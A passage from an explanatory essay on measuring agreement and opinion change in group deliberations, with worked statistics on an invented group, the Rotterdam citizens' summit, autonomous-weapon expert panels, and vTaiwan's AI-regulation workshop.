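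Before the discussion, the distances from SHPA to the six people's rankings are 0, 1, 2, 4, 2 and 3, which add up to 12. HSPA also has a total of 12, and no strict order has a lower total. Three people prefer safety to honesty and three prefer the reverse, so it makes no difference which comes first, and a ranking with the two tied also has a total of 12. After the discussion, the median rankings are the same, but the total distance has fallen to 6. There were six swaps, so each one brought someone closer to the median.

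In a group this small, one person can decide the median. If Person 1 had put honesty first, HSPA would have been the only median ranking. The study of five models had 15,000 rankings, and its consensus order stayed the same in all 1,000 resamples of the data.

Pigmans uses the median ranking to calculate group proximity, the average rank correlation between members' rankings and their group's median ranking. Because the median can contain ties, the calculation counts half-flips. One half-flip makes two neighbouring options equal, and a second completes the swap. With four options, the largest possible distance is 12 half-flips, or six full swaps, although the article's appendix at one point gives it as 12 full flips. If x is the average number of half-flips between the members and the median, then:

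group proximity = 1 − x/6

At the start, the six people's rankings are on average two swaps, or four half-flips, from the median, so their group proximity is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. Afterwards, the average distance is one swap and the group proximity is 0.67.

Pigmans describes the group proximity scale as running from −1, for maximal disagreement, to 1. Individual correlations have that range, but group proximity can't be negative. Suppose a group's average correlation with some ranking is −0.2. Reversing the ranking flips the sign of each person's correlation, so the group's average correlation with the reversed ranking is 0.2. The median fits the group at least as well as any other ranking, so its average correlation can't be negative. The lowest possible group proximity is 0, which two people with opposite rankings would have.

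A positive group proximity doesn't show that people agree. The three people in the Condorcet cycle disagree as much as three people can, yet their group proximity is 0.11.

### The Rotterdam citizens' summit

After terrorist attacks in Paris, the mayor of Rotterdam wanted residents to discuss how to preserve stability in the city. The city council and Lokaal, a local non-profit that promotes democratic initiatives, invited 5,500 people at random, spread evenly over the neighbourhoods, and 1,145 responded. At the summit, on 1 July 2017, they sat in groups of up to ten, each with a trained chairperson. Participants had chosen one of five topics: education and upbringing, social media, living together in the neighbourhood, identity, or radicalisation. Each group first agreed on a specific question within its topic, then spent 80 minutes on a procedure that Pigmans calls value deliberation:

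1. The group proposes four realistic solutions.
2. It lists arguments for and against each one.
3. Each person secretly ranks the solutions.
4. Participants name the values they consider relevant to each solution, from a prepared list or in their own words.
5. They discuss these values. The chairperson asks who wrote down a value and why, and whether everyone agrees that it is relevant.
6. Each person secretly ranks the solutions again.
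7. The group compares the two sets of rankings and discusses any differences.

The procedure was meant to help participants understand each other, without requiring them to agree. Pigmans expected that talking about values could lead to a meta-consensus and, because it would be new to almost everyone, would reduce the advantage of skilled debaters. The chairpersons gave everyone a turn to speak at each step to limit how much a few people could dominate.

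Some groups had absentees or submitted incomplete data, so the analysis covers 61 groups of three to nine people. Their average group proximity was 0.61 in the first ranking and 0.63 in the second. In a group of six, one swap towards the median by one person raises proximity by about 0.06, so the average rise of 0.02 is roughly what one such swap in every third group would produce.

The average change was small, but in two groups that discussed identity, proximity fell by 0.33 and 0.28, or about one swap per member. Average proximity rose from 0.57 to 0.63 in groups that discussed radicalisation and fell from 0.67 to 0.65 in those that discussed social media. Pigmans mentions several possible reasons for the differences between topics, including that the topics attracted different people. Participants chose their own topic, so we can't tell from the data whether the topic itself mattered.

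The first ranking came after each group had written and debated its solutions, so the 0.61 already includes any agreement formed by then. No group ranked the solutions twice without discussing values in between.

A short survey at the end asked whether participants now understood other people's perspectives better. Of the 380 who completed it, 72% reported more understanding and none reported less. This result seems much more positive than the rankings, but the two measure different things. *Value Deliberation* (Pigmans, 2020) breaks the answers down by what happened to each respondent's group. About 81% of respondents in groups whose rankings moved apart reported more understanding, compared with 72% in groups whose proximity stayed the same and 64% in groups that converged.

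Learning why others disagree may have made some people more certain of their own order. That would fit the summit's aim, but the survey is weak evidence for it. People judged their own understanding straight after a long event, and members of the same group had the same conversation, so their answers are not independent. Still, based on these figures, an organiser who wants to increase understanding probably shouldn't use convergence to measure it.

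### Why small groups seem to agree more

Group proximity also differed with group size. It fell from 0.69 to 0.67 in the 19 groups of five or fewer people and rose from 0.54 to 0.61 in the 25 groups of seven or more. Pigmans suggests that members of small groups have more time to explain themselves, and that larger groups benefit more from a structured procedure.

Part of the difference may come from the calculation. The median ranking is chosen to fit the members, and it is easier to fit three people than nine. A single person is always at the median, so their group proximity is 1.

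Tang (2018), in *Mallows Ranking Models*, studied a related problem using a model in which people's rankings scatter around an unknown central ranking and a parameter describes how tightly they cluster. Tang proved that the usual estimate of this parameter is too high on average, however many rankings there are. One step in the proof also applies to group proximity. The fitted central ranking is always at least as close to the sample as the true one, so people look more tightly clustered than they are. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) gives the extreme case in which everyone in a sample happens to give the same ranking. The estimate is then infinite, even when the underlying agreement is moderate. Such a coincidence is much more likely with three people than with nine.

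For four options, one can estimate how large the effect would be if people ranked at random. In a group of three, all three people order a given pair of options the same way a quarter of the time, which makes the majority's lead 1 as a share of the group. Otherwise they split two to one, and the lead is 1/3. The average lead is 0.5. If the median follows the majority on every pair, group proximity equals this average. Condorcet cycles sometimes make that impossible, so 0.5 is an upper limit on the expected group proximity. The limit is 0.38 for four or five people, 0.31 for six or seven, and 0.27 for eight or nine.

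Random rankings would therefore give small groups an advantage of very roughly 0.1. The actual difference in Rotterdam was 0.15 in the first ranking and 0.06 in the second. The advantage is smaller when people agree, as many of these groups did, so fitting the median probably explains some but not all of the first difference. It doesn't explain why the large groups rose by 0.07, since their size was the same both times.

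The average correlation between pairs of members would be a better basis for comparing groups of different sizes, because it involves no fitted ranking. The Rotterdam data are public, so this check would be simple to carry out. The invented group shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Before | After | Expected from six random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
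| Mean pairwise Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise Kendall's tau | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Group proximity | 0.33 | 0.67 | At most 0.31 |

The last two rows are both based on Kendall's tau. At the start, the six people's rankings had an average correlation of almost zero with each other, but 0.33 with the ranking that fitted them best. A reader who saw only the group proximity might think they already agreed somewhat, when their agreement was close to chance.

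### How the list of options affects the result

Every Rotterdam group ranked its own four solutions. Pigmans argues that group proximity makes groups comparable, but the result also depends on which solutions the group listed. A group with one clearly bad solution will agree more easily than a group with four good ones.

To see the size of this effect in the invented group, suppose the form had included a fifth value, the developer's profit, and all six people had ranked it last. Their opinions about the other four values haven't changed, and the discussion hasn't started. W would be 0.58 instead of 0.17, and group proximity would be 0.60 instead of 0.33, because the fifth value adds four pairs of values on which everyone agrees.

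Autonomy has a similar effect after the discussion, when five of the six people rank it last and it contributes 64 of the 118 points in Q. If the form had listed only safety, honesty and privacy, and people had kept them in the same order, W would have risen from 0.08 to 0.33. The group would still have converged, but the final W would have been half as high. Comparing the same group before and after avoids part of this problem because the list stays the same, but the problem remains when comparing two deliberations that used different lists.

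### What a ranking leaves out

Pigmans preferred rankings to ratings because participants can give everything a middle rating. But a forced ranking can record differences that people don't feel.

Suppose Persons 1 to 4 think after the discussion that safety and honesty are equally important. The form doesn't allow ties, so two of them write safety first and two write honesty first, which the calculation counts as disagreement. If they could have tied the two values, each would have been ranked 1.5, the average of positions 1 and 2. The rank totals would have been the same, but the largest possible Q would have been smaller, because tied rankings can't spread the totals as far. Didenko and colleagues use a version of W that corrects for this by subtracting an amount for each tie from the denominator, which would raise W from 0.66 to 0.70. Forced choices can also make rankings change over time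 when opinions haven't, since someone who is indifferent may write a different order on the second form.

Because rankings don't record strength of feeling, a count of swaps gives equal weight to changes that may have differed greatly in importance. Person 3 moved privacy above autonomy at the bottom of the list, and may have reordered two values that hardly mattered to them. Person 5 replaced privacy with safety at the top, and may have given up a firm conviction. If the AI developer plans to act only on the group's first priority, only Person 5's swap could affect the decision.

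Finally, a ranking doesn't show whether people find any of the options acceptable. Suppose six people rank four periods for which a chatbot company could store their conversations, and all of them order the periods from shortest (30 days) to longest, so W is 1. All six might still think the company shouldn't store the conversations at all. In that case, they agree about which option is least bad, and reporting "full consensus on the 30-day policy" would misrepresent them.

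An organiser can recover some of this information by also asking people to rate each option, or to mark the point in their ranking below which they would reject everything. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* analyses rankings and ratings together for grant review panels. *How should we aggregate ratings?* extends W to ratings and separately measures how similarly people use the scale.

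## Two expert panels that re-ranked the actions of an autonomous weapon

In November 2021, two panels of experts followed the procedure from the Rotterdam summit to discuss an autonomous weapon, one that can attack a target without a person's approval. Verdiesen first published the study with Virginia Dignum in 2022, then described the panels in a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). The analysis covers twelve people, who ranked six options before and after they discussed values. The only change in the group's ranking was that two options swapped places. Verdiesen concludes from this that discussing values changes people's preferences, sometimes without their noticing.

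### The scenario and the six options

In the scenario, an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised bombs. It detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. Participants ranked the following options from most to least acceptable.

| Option | What the drone identifies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Warns the soldiers and does nothing more |
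| B | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Asks permission to attack |
| C | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Attacks automatically |
| D | Three armed members of an opposing group, recognised by their faces with 99% confidence | Attacks automatically |
| E | The same three people, with the same confidence | Informs the commander and asks permission to attack |
| F | – | "None of the options is acceptable" |

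Verdiesen wrote the options and piloted them with eight researchers, whereas in Rotterdam each group had proposed its own solutions. A fixed list makes it possible to combine rankings from different sessions, but the experts couldn't add an option such as moving the soldiers back.

### How the sessions worked

Everything took place online because of the pandemic. Three days before the session, participants received a questionnaire that asked them to name one advantage and one disadvantage of each action and then rank the actions. During the session, a second questionnaire asked which values were relevant to each action and whether the action promoted or threatened them. Participants then discussed their answers and ranked the actions again. This design was in one respect cleaner than the one in Rotterdam, where groups had debated their solutions before the first ranking.

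Verdiesen invited 33 experts, and 14 took part, six in the first session and eight in the second. One person in the first session hadn't completed the first questionnaire in time, and one in the second completed the second questionnaire before the discussion. Excluding them left five usable pairs of rankings from the first session and seven from the second. Judging by the percentages in the thesis, these twelve participants were four researchers, three people from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, two policymakers, two people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation.

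Excluding the person who finished early made sense, since the discussion couldn't have influenced that second ranking. But this person's two rankings would have been interesting to see, because they were the only ones in the study that could show how an expert's answers vary over a few days without a discussion. One person isn't enough to establish how much variation is normal, but even a swap or two would have been a useful warning that rankings can change without discussion.

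### The values they chose, and the meaning of 99%

Participants chose from a list of 16 values, highlighting safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. When Verdiesen asked what was missing, they mentioned several more, including the mental health of the troops and the law-of-war principles of distinction, necessity and precaution. They did not highlight human dignity, which was on the list, although some had named the dehumanisation of the target as a disadvantage.

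The discussion revealed a disagreement about the technology that the rankings alone would not have shown. An expert in computer vision considered 99% confidence too uncertain and thought it made the system harder to understand without improving it. Military participants without that expertise took the same figure as a sign of greater reliability. Another participant was uncomfortable with the image recognition and raised concerns about privacy. Two people with the same values could therefore rank option D differently because they disagreed about how the technology works.

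Verdiesen also concludes that trust in the weapon's decisions is crucial. Trust was on the list of 16 values but was not one of the eight that participants highlighted. The evidence for its importance comes from the closing conversation, in which some participants trusted human judgment more and one argued that AI can make fewer errors than people.

### One swap in the group order

The group ranked the six options A, B, E, C, D, F before the discussion and A, B, E, D, C, F afterwards, so 14 of the 15 pairs stayed in the same order. Both times, it preferred the three options that leave the decision to attack with a person to the two in which the drone attacks automatically.

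Participants may have swapped C and D because they wanted a drone that attacks by itself to identify its targets first. But the group ranked B above E both times, so it preferred the version without facial recognition when a person had to give permission. Perhaps participants saw identification as a safeguard only when nobody else would check the target. Or they may have found C and D about equally bad.

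Verdiesen used a Borda count in which the option with the lowest total wins. With twelve people, one person's changed ranking can reverse a narrow lead. Suppose seven people rank C directly above D, four rank D directly above C, and one ranks D two places above C. The seven give C an advantage of seven points and the other five give D an advantage of six, so C leads by one point. If one of the seven then swaps the two options, D leads by one point.

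Reversing a wider lead would have required more people to change their rankings. The thesis doesn't list the individual rankings, so readers can't tell how many people moved C or D, or whether the twelve agreed more after the discussion than before.

### Ranking "none of the options is acceptable"

Taken literally, option F is a verdict on the five actions, A to E, so participants who reject all five should rank it first and everyone else should rank it last. But a participant who ranks F third may mean that the two options above it are acceptable and the three below it are not. Another may rank it last because it seems out of place in a list of actions. The questions about advantages, disadvantages and values covered only A to E, so the answers don't show how participants understood F.

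The group ranked F last both times, but some members may still have found no option acceptable. F would have come last even if two of the twelve had ranked it first, as long as the other ten ranked it last and the group was about evenly divided over C and D.

F can also affect the order of the other options. In the example in which C leads by one point, suppose two of the people who rank D directly above C move F from last place to between D and C. C drops a place in both rankings, so D now leads by one point, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is more acceptable and seven of the twelve still prefer C. Asking about acceptability in a separate question would avoid this problem.

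### Two conversations in one ranking

The twelve experts met in two groups so that everyone could contribute. Delft Design for Values, the institute that provides the spreadsheet Verdiesen used to calculate the group orders, recommends at most ten people per group. But the published orders combine the two sessions, even though the twelve experts never met as a single group.

The combined order could hide opposite changes in the two sessions. Suppose everyone ranks C and D next to each other. In the session with five usable rankings, three people prefer C before the discussion and nobody does afterwards. In the session with seven, the number who prefer C rises from four to five. Support for C falls from seven of the twelve people to five, so D moves ahead of C in the combined order. A reader would conclude that discussing values made D more acceptable, although support for C rose in the larger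 session. Reporting each session's order separately would have shown whether this happened.

### Did people change without noticing?

At the end of the sessions, Verdiesen asked participants whether they had changed their rankings. Some said they had, deliberately, but most said they hadn't, or hadn't meant to. Since the group ranking had changed, Verdiesen suggests that the discussion led some people to change their rankings unconsciously.

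The people who deliberately changed their order could have caused the swap by themselves, in which case those who said they hadn't changed theirs may have been right. Participants were also answering from memory about a ranking they had made before the session, and Verdiesen hadn't yet calculated the results. Someone may have forgotten where they originally put C.

Even if some people reordered the options without realising it, the discussion may not have been the reason, because people who find two options almost equal can order them differently on different days. If all twelve experts considered C and D equally bad, ranked them next to each other and chose their order at random each time, there would be a 30% chance that one option led in the first round and the other in the second. Given their argument about the 99%, the experts were probably not all indifferent between C and D, so the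 true chance may have been lower. However, a swap between any other neighbouring options would also have counted as a change.

The order of the options on the form may also have affected the final ranking. In the printed questionnaire, both ranking questions list the options as A, B, E, D, C, F, which matches the group's final order. Many online surveys ask people to rank options by dragging them. If this one did, anyone who left the list unchanged would have submitted that order, and a few tired participants at the end of a session could have caused the swap. This is only a possibility, because the printed list may differ from what participants saw. Shuffling the options for each person would have ruled it out.

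Verdiesen could test part of the explanation with the existing data. In the pilot, a person's two questionnaires couldn't be linked, but Verdiesen corrected this for the actual study. Comparing each person's two rankings with what they said about them would show whether anyone had changed their ranking without noticing, but not whether the discussion caused the change.

One participant said the discussion had changed how she read the options. This is direct evidence that the discussion affected her, but it may have changed her understanding of the scenario rather than her values. Verdiesen concludes more broadly that discussion influences people's perceptions of their values. Yet participants chose their values only once, before the discussion, so the study did not measure whether those choices changed.

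### What "acceptable" means

An earlier article, *Measuring moral acceptability in E-deliberation* (Verdiesen, Dignum and Van Den Hoven, 2018), helps clarify what the experts were ranking. It distinguishes *social acceptance*, what people in fact accept, from *moral acceptability*, an ethical judgment about whether they should accept it. For example, residents may support a ban on polluting vehicles that shop owners oppose. A vote can record these preferences, but it doesn't settle whether the ban distributes its costs fairly.

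The article presents a prototype of an online platform that measures the two separately. Participants vote by ranking the options, and the software combines their rankings with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of options. Under this method, moving option F could have reversed the order of C and D only if the group's majority preferences formed a cycle.

Participants rate the moral acceptability of each alternative by answering seven questions about harm, fairness and respect for authority, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Verdiesen and colleagues adapted the questions from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test of which moral concerns matter to a person, because students found the original wording hard to apply. The researchers acknowledge that the new wording affects the test's validity, which they did not check.

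Averaging the answers is also problematic. One question about harm is whether someone will suffer emotionally, and another is whether someone will care for a weak or vulnerable person. Agreement counts against the proposal on the first question and for it on the second, so a simple average of the two means little unless the software reverses one of the scales.

The weapons panels didn't use these questions. The twelve experts were asked to rank the options by acceptability, but their combined answers measure the options' social acceptance within the group. The group's preference for option A doesn't show that a warning would be the morally right response, particularly since participants also worried about reacting too late to a threat.

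### How often rankings changed in Rotterdam

Verdiesen and colleagues also report preliminary results from the Rotterdam summit, which used the discussion of values instead of the moral questionnaire. Half of the participants changed their ranking, and the group's first choice changed in 15 of 65 discussions. One group asked how to make educators aware of the skills children need. At first it preferred more dialogue between schools and parents, but after discussing values it put drama lessons about social themes first. Two neighbouring options swapped places, as in the weapons study, but here the swap changed the group's first choice.

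About half of the Rotterdam residents changed their rankings. At that rate, about six of the twelve weapons experts would have changed theirs, yet most of the experts said they hadn't changed anything. This gives some support to the idea that people changed their rankings without noticing. But the rate includes any ordinary inconsistency, and many of the changes must have cancelled out, since average group proximity at the summit barely rose.

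In these preliminary results, 77% of the residents who had changed their ranking reported a better understanding of the others, compared with 60.5% of those who hadn't. The weapons questionnaires had no question about mutual understanding, although it is the main purpose of the method.

### When twelve experts are enough

Verdiesen defends the small sample by appealing to *information power*, the idea that a study needs fewer participants the more relevant information its sample holds. *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016) proposes this as an alternative to the usual standard of saturation, which researchers apply inconsistently. In Verdiesen's account, information power depends on the study's aim, how specific the participants' knowledge is, the use of established theory, the quality of the dialogue and the method of analysis. Verdiesen argues that the panels had high information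 power because the aim was narrow, the participants were experts, the dialogue was strong and there was only one scenario to analyse.

This is a reasonable defence of the study's qualitative findings. One good conversation is enough to discover that a computer vision expert and a soldier can interpret "99% confidence" in opposite ways. A developer could use that finding to rewrite the information a commander sees, without knowing how many experts hold each view. Similarly, a single participant can point out an important value missing from the list.

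But knowledgeable participants don't make a small change in a group ranking more reliable. An expert can be undecided between C and D, and a rich discussion doesn't show what the same people would have answered without it. Verdiesen used no statistical techniques because the data were qualitative, but a group order calculated from people's rankings is numerical. Information power doesn't address whether the study had enough participants to detect a change in that order, which is a question of statistical power.

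As a further check, Verdiesen invited four outside experts to comment on the results, and two replied. The response form included questions about whether the findings were relevant to their work, whether they acknowledged or disputed them, and how they could use them. Both said the results were usable. They had received a summary of the findings and conclusions, from which they could judge whether the study was useful but not whether the discussion had caused the swap.

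## Measuring change in agreement ratings

Agreement ratings can change in four ways that reports often run together.

The invented group rated the statement that an AI system should refuse any request that could help someone cause harm. The *shift in the mean* is 0.17, from 4.5 to 4.67. The *spread* falls from a standard deviation of 1.87 to 0.82. Four of the six people *change their rating*. Nobody *crosses the neutral point* of 4, although Persons 1 and 2 move from disagreement to neutral. An organiser could truthfully report that average opinion barely changed, that views converged sharply, that two-thirds of the group changed their rating, or that no opponent became a supporter.

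### What each figure leaves out

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. The share of people who changed their rating counts a move of one step the same as a move of six. That share also depends on the scale, since almost anyone who answers twice on a slider from 0 to 100 will give two slightly different numbers.

Counting moves across the neutral point comes closest to counting votes, but it ignores any movement that stays on one side. Other cut-offs have a similar weakness. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts with two rounds of questionnaires and used percentage thresholds to label consensus on each question as high, medium or low. Each expert counts for 3.4 percentage points, enough to change a label when the result is close to a threshold.

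Some researchers measure movement towards the neutral point instead. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI system. The score is the second rating minus the first for those who started below 50, and the first minus the second for those who started above 50. A positive score counts as moderation. In the invented group, with 4 as the midpoint, Person 1 would score 2, Persons 2, 5 and 6 would score 1 each, and Person 4 would score 0. Person 3 starts at the midpoint and has no score. The average is 1, six times the shift in the mean. But the formula fails for people who cross the midpoint. Someone who goes from 40 to 80 gets a moderation score of 40, despite starting 10 points from neutral and ending 30 points away.

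### Testing a fall in spread

The paired t-test in the first section tests only for a shift in the mean. The *Pitman-Morgan test*, published in 1939, checks for a change in spread between two sets of ratings from the same people. It correlates the sum of each person's two ratings with the difference between them.

| Person | Before | After | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
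| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 11 | −1 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 13 | −1 |

People with low sums moved up and people with high sums moved down, so the correlation is strongly negative, at −0.92. The test works because (after + before) × (after − before) equals after² − before². For the same reason, the covariance of the sums and differences, which is the correlation before scaling, equals the second *variance* (the squared standard deviation) minus the first. If the spread is the same both times, the correlation is zero. To get a p-value for n people, one converts the correlation r into a t statistic:

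t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

For the six people, the paired t-test gives t = −4.64 and p ≈ 0.01. An ordinary F-test, which treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, gives p ≈ 0.09. The paired test is more sensitive here because people's first and second ratings are closely related.

Correlating each person's change with the sum of their two ratings treats both occasions equally and avoids the bias that comes from using the first rating alone. The correlation between first rating and change is −0.96 in the invented group, but regression to the mean would usually make it negative even if the spread had not changed. For example, if the standard deviation is the same both times and the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between first rating and change is −0.5.

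The p-value of 0.01 is less reliable than it looks. The test assumes that ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, which can't be checked with six whole numbers, so an exact test on the same ratings is safer. The test also gives too many false positives when a few answers lie far from the others, as when nearly everyone chooses 6 and one or two people choose 1. A larger sample doesn't fix this.

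### The vTaiwan workshop on AI regulation

vTaiwan is a volunteer community that organises public discussions of policy in Taiwan. It began as a joint project with the government but no longer has direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, Yang and Bachmann (2025), who helped to design the process, report on its workshop about AI regulation in Taipei on 20 December 2024.

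Before the workshop, 104 people voted online using Polis, software that lets participants submit statements and vote on one another's. Polis groups people who vote alike, and it identified five opinion groups. The organisers chose the five statements that most divided the online voters and took them to the workshop, which 44 people attended. Anyone could come, and some attendees had not voted online. Nobody collected demographic data.

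For each statement, participants first used their phones or computers to vote on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Moderators then invited people with different opinions to explain their reasons. Finally, participants voted again, and the moderators asked them to reflect on any change and share the reasons for it.

| Statement | Changed their vote | Mean before and after | Consensus Index before and after | Polarisation Index |
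|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban AI political propaganda | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 0.00, −0.23 | 0.41, 0.42 | 0.94 |
| 2. AI companies should disclose algorithms and data | 17 of 32 (53.1%) | −0.03, −0.34 | 0.43, 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3. Leave AI's effects on industry to the market | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | −0.53, −0.57 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 4. Governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes | 11 of 29 (37.9%) | −0.17, 0.69 | 0.41, 0.43 | 0.91 |
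| 5. AI developers must be accountable for harm from AI content | 14 of 31 (45.2%) | −0.29, −0.03 | 0.44, 0.47 | 0.88 |

The results for each statement include 29 to 32 of the 44 attendees. The published means from before and after the discussion fit the same count for each statement. On statement 4, for example, they are −5/29 and 20/29. The results therefore probably include only people who voted both times, which is the right basis for measuring change. But if people who disliked the discussion were less likely to vote again, their opinions are missing from both means.

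A study that reports the share of people who changed their vote should also report a mean, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. For statement 3, nine people changed their vote, but the sum of all 30 votes went only from −16 to −17.

By contrast, the mean for statement 4 rose by 0.86, from slight disagreement to agreement. The 11 people who changed their ratings must have moved up by a combined 25 points, or about 2.3 steps each on average, which is roughly the distance from "disagree" to "agree". However those points were divided, a paired t-test would give a p-value below 0.05. Testing five statements calls for a stricter threshold, and the test assumes that participants' ratings are independent, although they had just heard the same arguments. Still, this is the best evidence in the study that opinion moved in one direction.

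### What the two indices measure

The Consensus Index is 1/(1 + standard deviation). It equals 1 when everyone gives the same answer and falls as answers spread out. The Polarisation Index is the standard deviation after the discussion divided by the standard deviation before it, so a value below 1 means the spread fell.

These definitions come from the caption to the results chart. In the article's text, Yang and Bachmann define the Consensus Index as the share of people who hold the majority opinion, and the Polarisation Index as the standard deviation divided by the range of the scale. The numbers fit only the caption's definitions, because no whole number of people out of 30 makes 41%, and a standard deviation divided by the range can't be much more than 0.5.

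The standard deviation equals 1 divided by the Consensus Index, minus 1. On statement 5, an index of 0.44 means a standard deviation of 1/0.44 − 1 = 1.27, and an index of 0.47 means 1.13.

| Statement | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propaganda | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| 2. Disclosure | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 3. Market | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| 4. Stereotypes | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| 5. Accountability | 1.27 | 1.13 |

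If equal numbers of people choose each of the five answers, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the Consensus Index is 0.41. Statements 1 and 4 started at that level. After the discussion, answers on whether to ban AI propaganda were still spread almost as widely as random answers would be.

The Consensus Index can't fall to 0 on this scale. Even if half the group strongly disagrees and half strongly agrees, the standard deviation is 2 and the index is 0.33. The index also depends on the units. The invented group's ratings give 0.35 before and 0.55 after, but if the organiser converted the same answers to a scale from 0 to 100, the index would go from 0.03 to 0.07. The Polarisation Index is a ratio, so it would be 0.44 on either scale.

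But a ratio doesn't measure how divided people are. The 0.95 for statement 3 means only that the spread hardly changed, and a group in near-total agreement could have the same ratio. Yang and Bachmann interpret the 0.95 as a sign of high and persistent polarisation, although people disagreed less about statement 3 at the start than about any of the others.

The name of the index adds to the confusion, because *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) uses "polarization index" for a different measure. The paper describes the Anthropic project in which members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot. Its index is close to 1 when the votes for and against a statement are evenly split, and close to 0 when one side has a clear majority. A value of 0.95 would mean a deep division in Anthropic's data but a 5% fall in spread in vTaiwan's.

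### Did the discussion reduce polarisation?

Yang and Bachmann conclude that deliberation "effectively fosters opinion shifts, reduces polarisation, and builds consensus", with an impact that varies by statement. The standard deviation fell for all five statements, but these falls are not independent, because largely the same people voted on all five. If they were independent, and each standard deviation was equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all five falling by chance would be 1 in 32.

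The article doesn't test whether the falls were larger than chance would produce. A Pitman-Morgan test requires each person's two votes, but the published figures limit what those votes could have been. On statement 5, 14 people changed their votes, for a net rise of 8 points. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.2, which would occur if 11 of them moved up one point and three moved down one. The same reasoning rules out a statistically significant fall for statements 1, 3 and 4. For statement 2, p could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.13, depending on how far the 17 people moved. vTaiwan has published the votes as open data, so anyone could calculate the exact p-values.

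The claim is therefore plausible for statement 2, on disclosure, where the spread fell by a quarter. For the other four statements, the spread fell by 5% to 12%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation among about 30 people. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how far the votes would have converged without discussion.

The voting system may also have contributed. It displayed results in real time, which Yang and Bachmann acknowledge could draw people towards the prevailing opinion. They suggest holding some votes in secret. Some participants also objected to the definitions and wording of the statements. If the discussion clarified what "disclose algorithms and data" meant, people who had interpreted the statement differently may have ended up interpreting it the same way, which would reduce the spread of ratings without any change in their values.

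Participants liked the method. On the same scale from −2 to 2, their agreement that the discussion had helped them learn new perspectives averaged 1.60. As at the Rotterdam summit, people reported learning a great deal, but their answers converged only a little.

vTaiwan presented the workshop's findings at a consultation held by Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission in March 2025. Its coordinator told People Powered that some of the feedback appeared in the commission's recommendations on a draft law, the AI Basic Act. The legislature passed the act on 23 December 2025, with transparency and accountability among its seven principles, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The ratings would have been a weak argument for either principle. After the discussion, the average vote was slightly against compulsory disclosure and almost exactly neutral on developers' accountability.

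### Near the ends of the scale

On a scale with fixed ends, the mean limits the spread. If the mean is 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, everyone must have answered 7. For a scale from L to H with a mean of M, the largest possible standard deviation, calculated by dividing by the number of people, is:

√((M − L)(H − M))

On the 1-to-7 scale, the largest possible standard deviation is 3 when the mean is 4, 2.24 when the mean is 6, and 1.08 when the mean is 6.8. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2022), in *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*, call this the boundary problem, which makes it harder to compare groups with different means.

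A discussion that persuades people can therefore look like one that unifies them. Suppose the six people start with the same ratings as before, from 2 to 7, and the discussion persuades each of them to go up by two points, or as far as the scale allows. Their ratings would be 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7. The standard deviation would fall from 1.87 to 1.26, even though the discussion had influenced everyone equally and in the same direction. Persons 5 and 6 might still disagree as much as before, but both would give a 7 because the scale goes no higher.

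One can correct for this by dividing the spread by the largest spread possible at that mean. *Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) develops this approach for several measures of variability. On vTaiwan's statement 4, the standard deviation fell by about 9%, but the mean had moved away from the centre of the scale, which lowered the largest possible standard deviation by 6%. Relative to that maximum, the standard deviation fell by only about 3%.

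In the actual data for the invented group, the mean hardly moves, so the end of the scale doesn't explain the convergence.

### Steps of unequal size

Means and standard deviations treat all the steps on a scale as equal, but going from 6 to 7 may take more conviction than going from 4 to 5. If that last step took three times as much conviction as any other, an analyst could code a 7 as 9. The invented group's mean would then fall from 4.83 to 4.67 instead of rising, so the direction of a small shift in the mean can depend on how the analyst numbers the answers. The spread still falls in this example, because the new coding increases the spread of only the first set of ratings.

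Experts on polarisation also give different weights to pairs of answers that are equally far apart. *A Polarized Discourse* used the judgments of 60 such experts to build an index that weights pairs of answers on a five-point scale. A pair in which one person disagrees (2) and the other agrees (4) has a weight of 1.07. A pair in which one strongly disagrees (1) and the other is neutral (3) has a weight of 0, although they are also two steps apart. The index counts only pairs on opposite sides of the neutral point. If a discussion moved one of two opponents to neutral, the index would no longer count any disagreement between them, whereas the standard deviation of their ratings would fall but stay above zero.

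### Two camps with a neutral average

A mean near the middle of the scale can describe a group of undecided people or a group with no undecided people. If three people answer 2 and three answer 6, the mean is 4, which nobody chose. A large standard deviation shows that answers are far apart, but not whether they form two camps.

Two other measures are common. The index *r*<sub>wg</sub> compares the variance of the answers with the variance they would have if people chose every answer equally often. For a scale with A possible answers, the latter is (A² − 1)/12, which is 4 on a seven-point scale, so:

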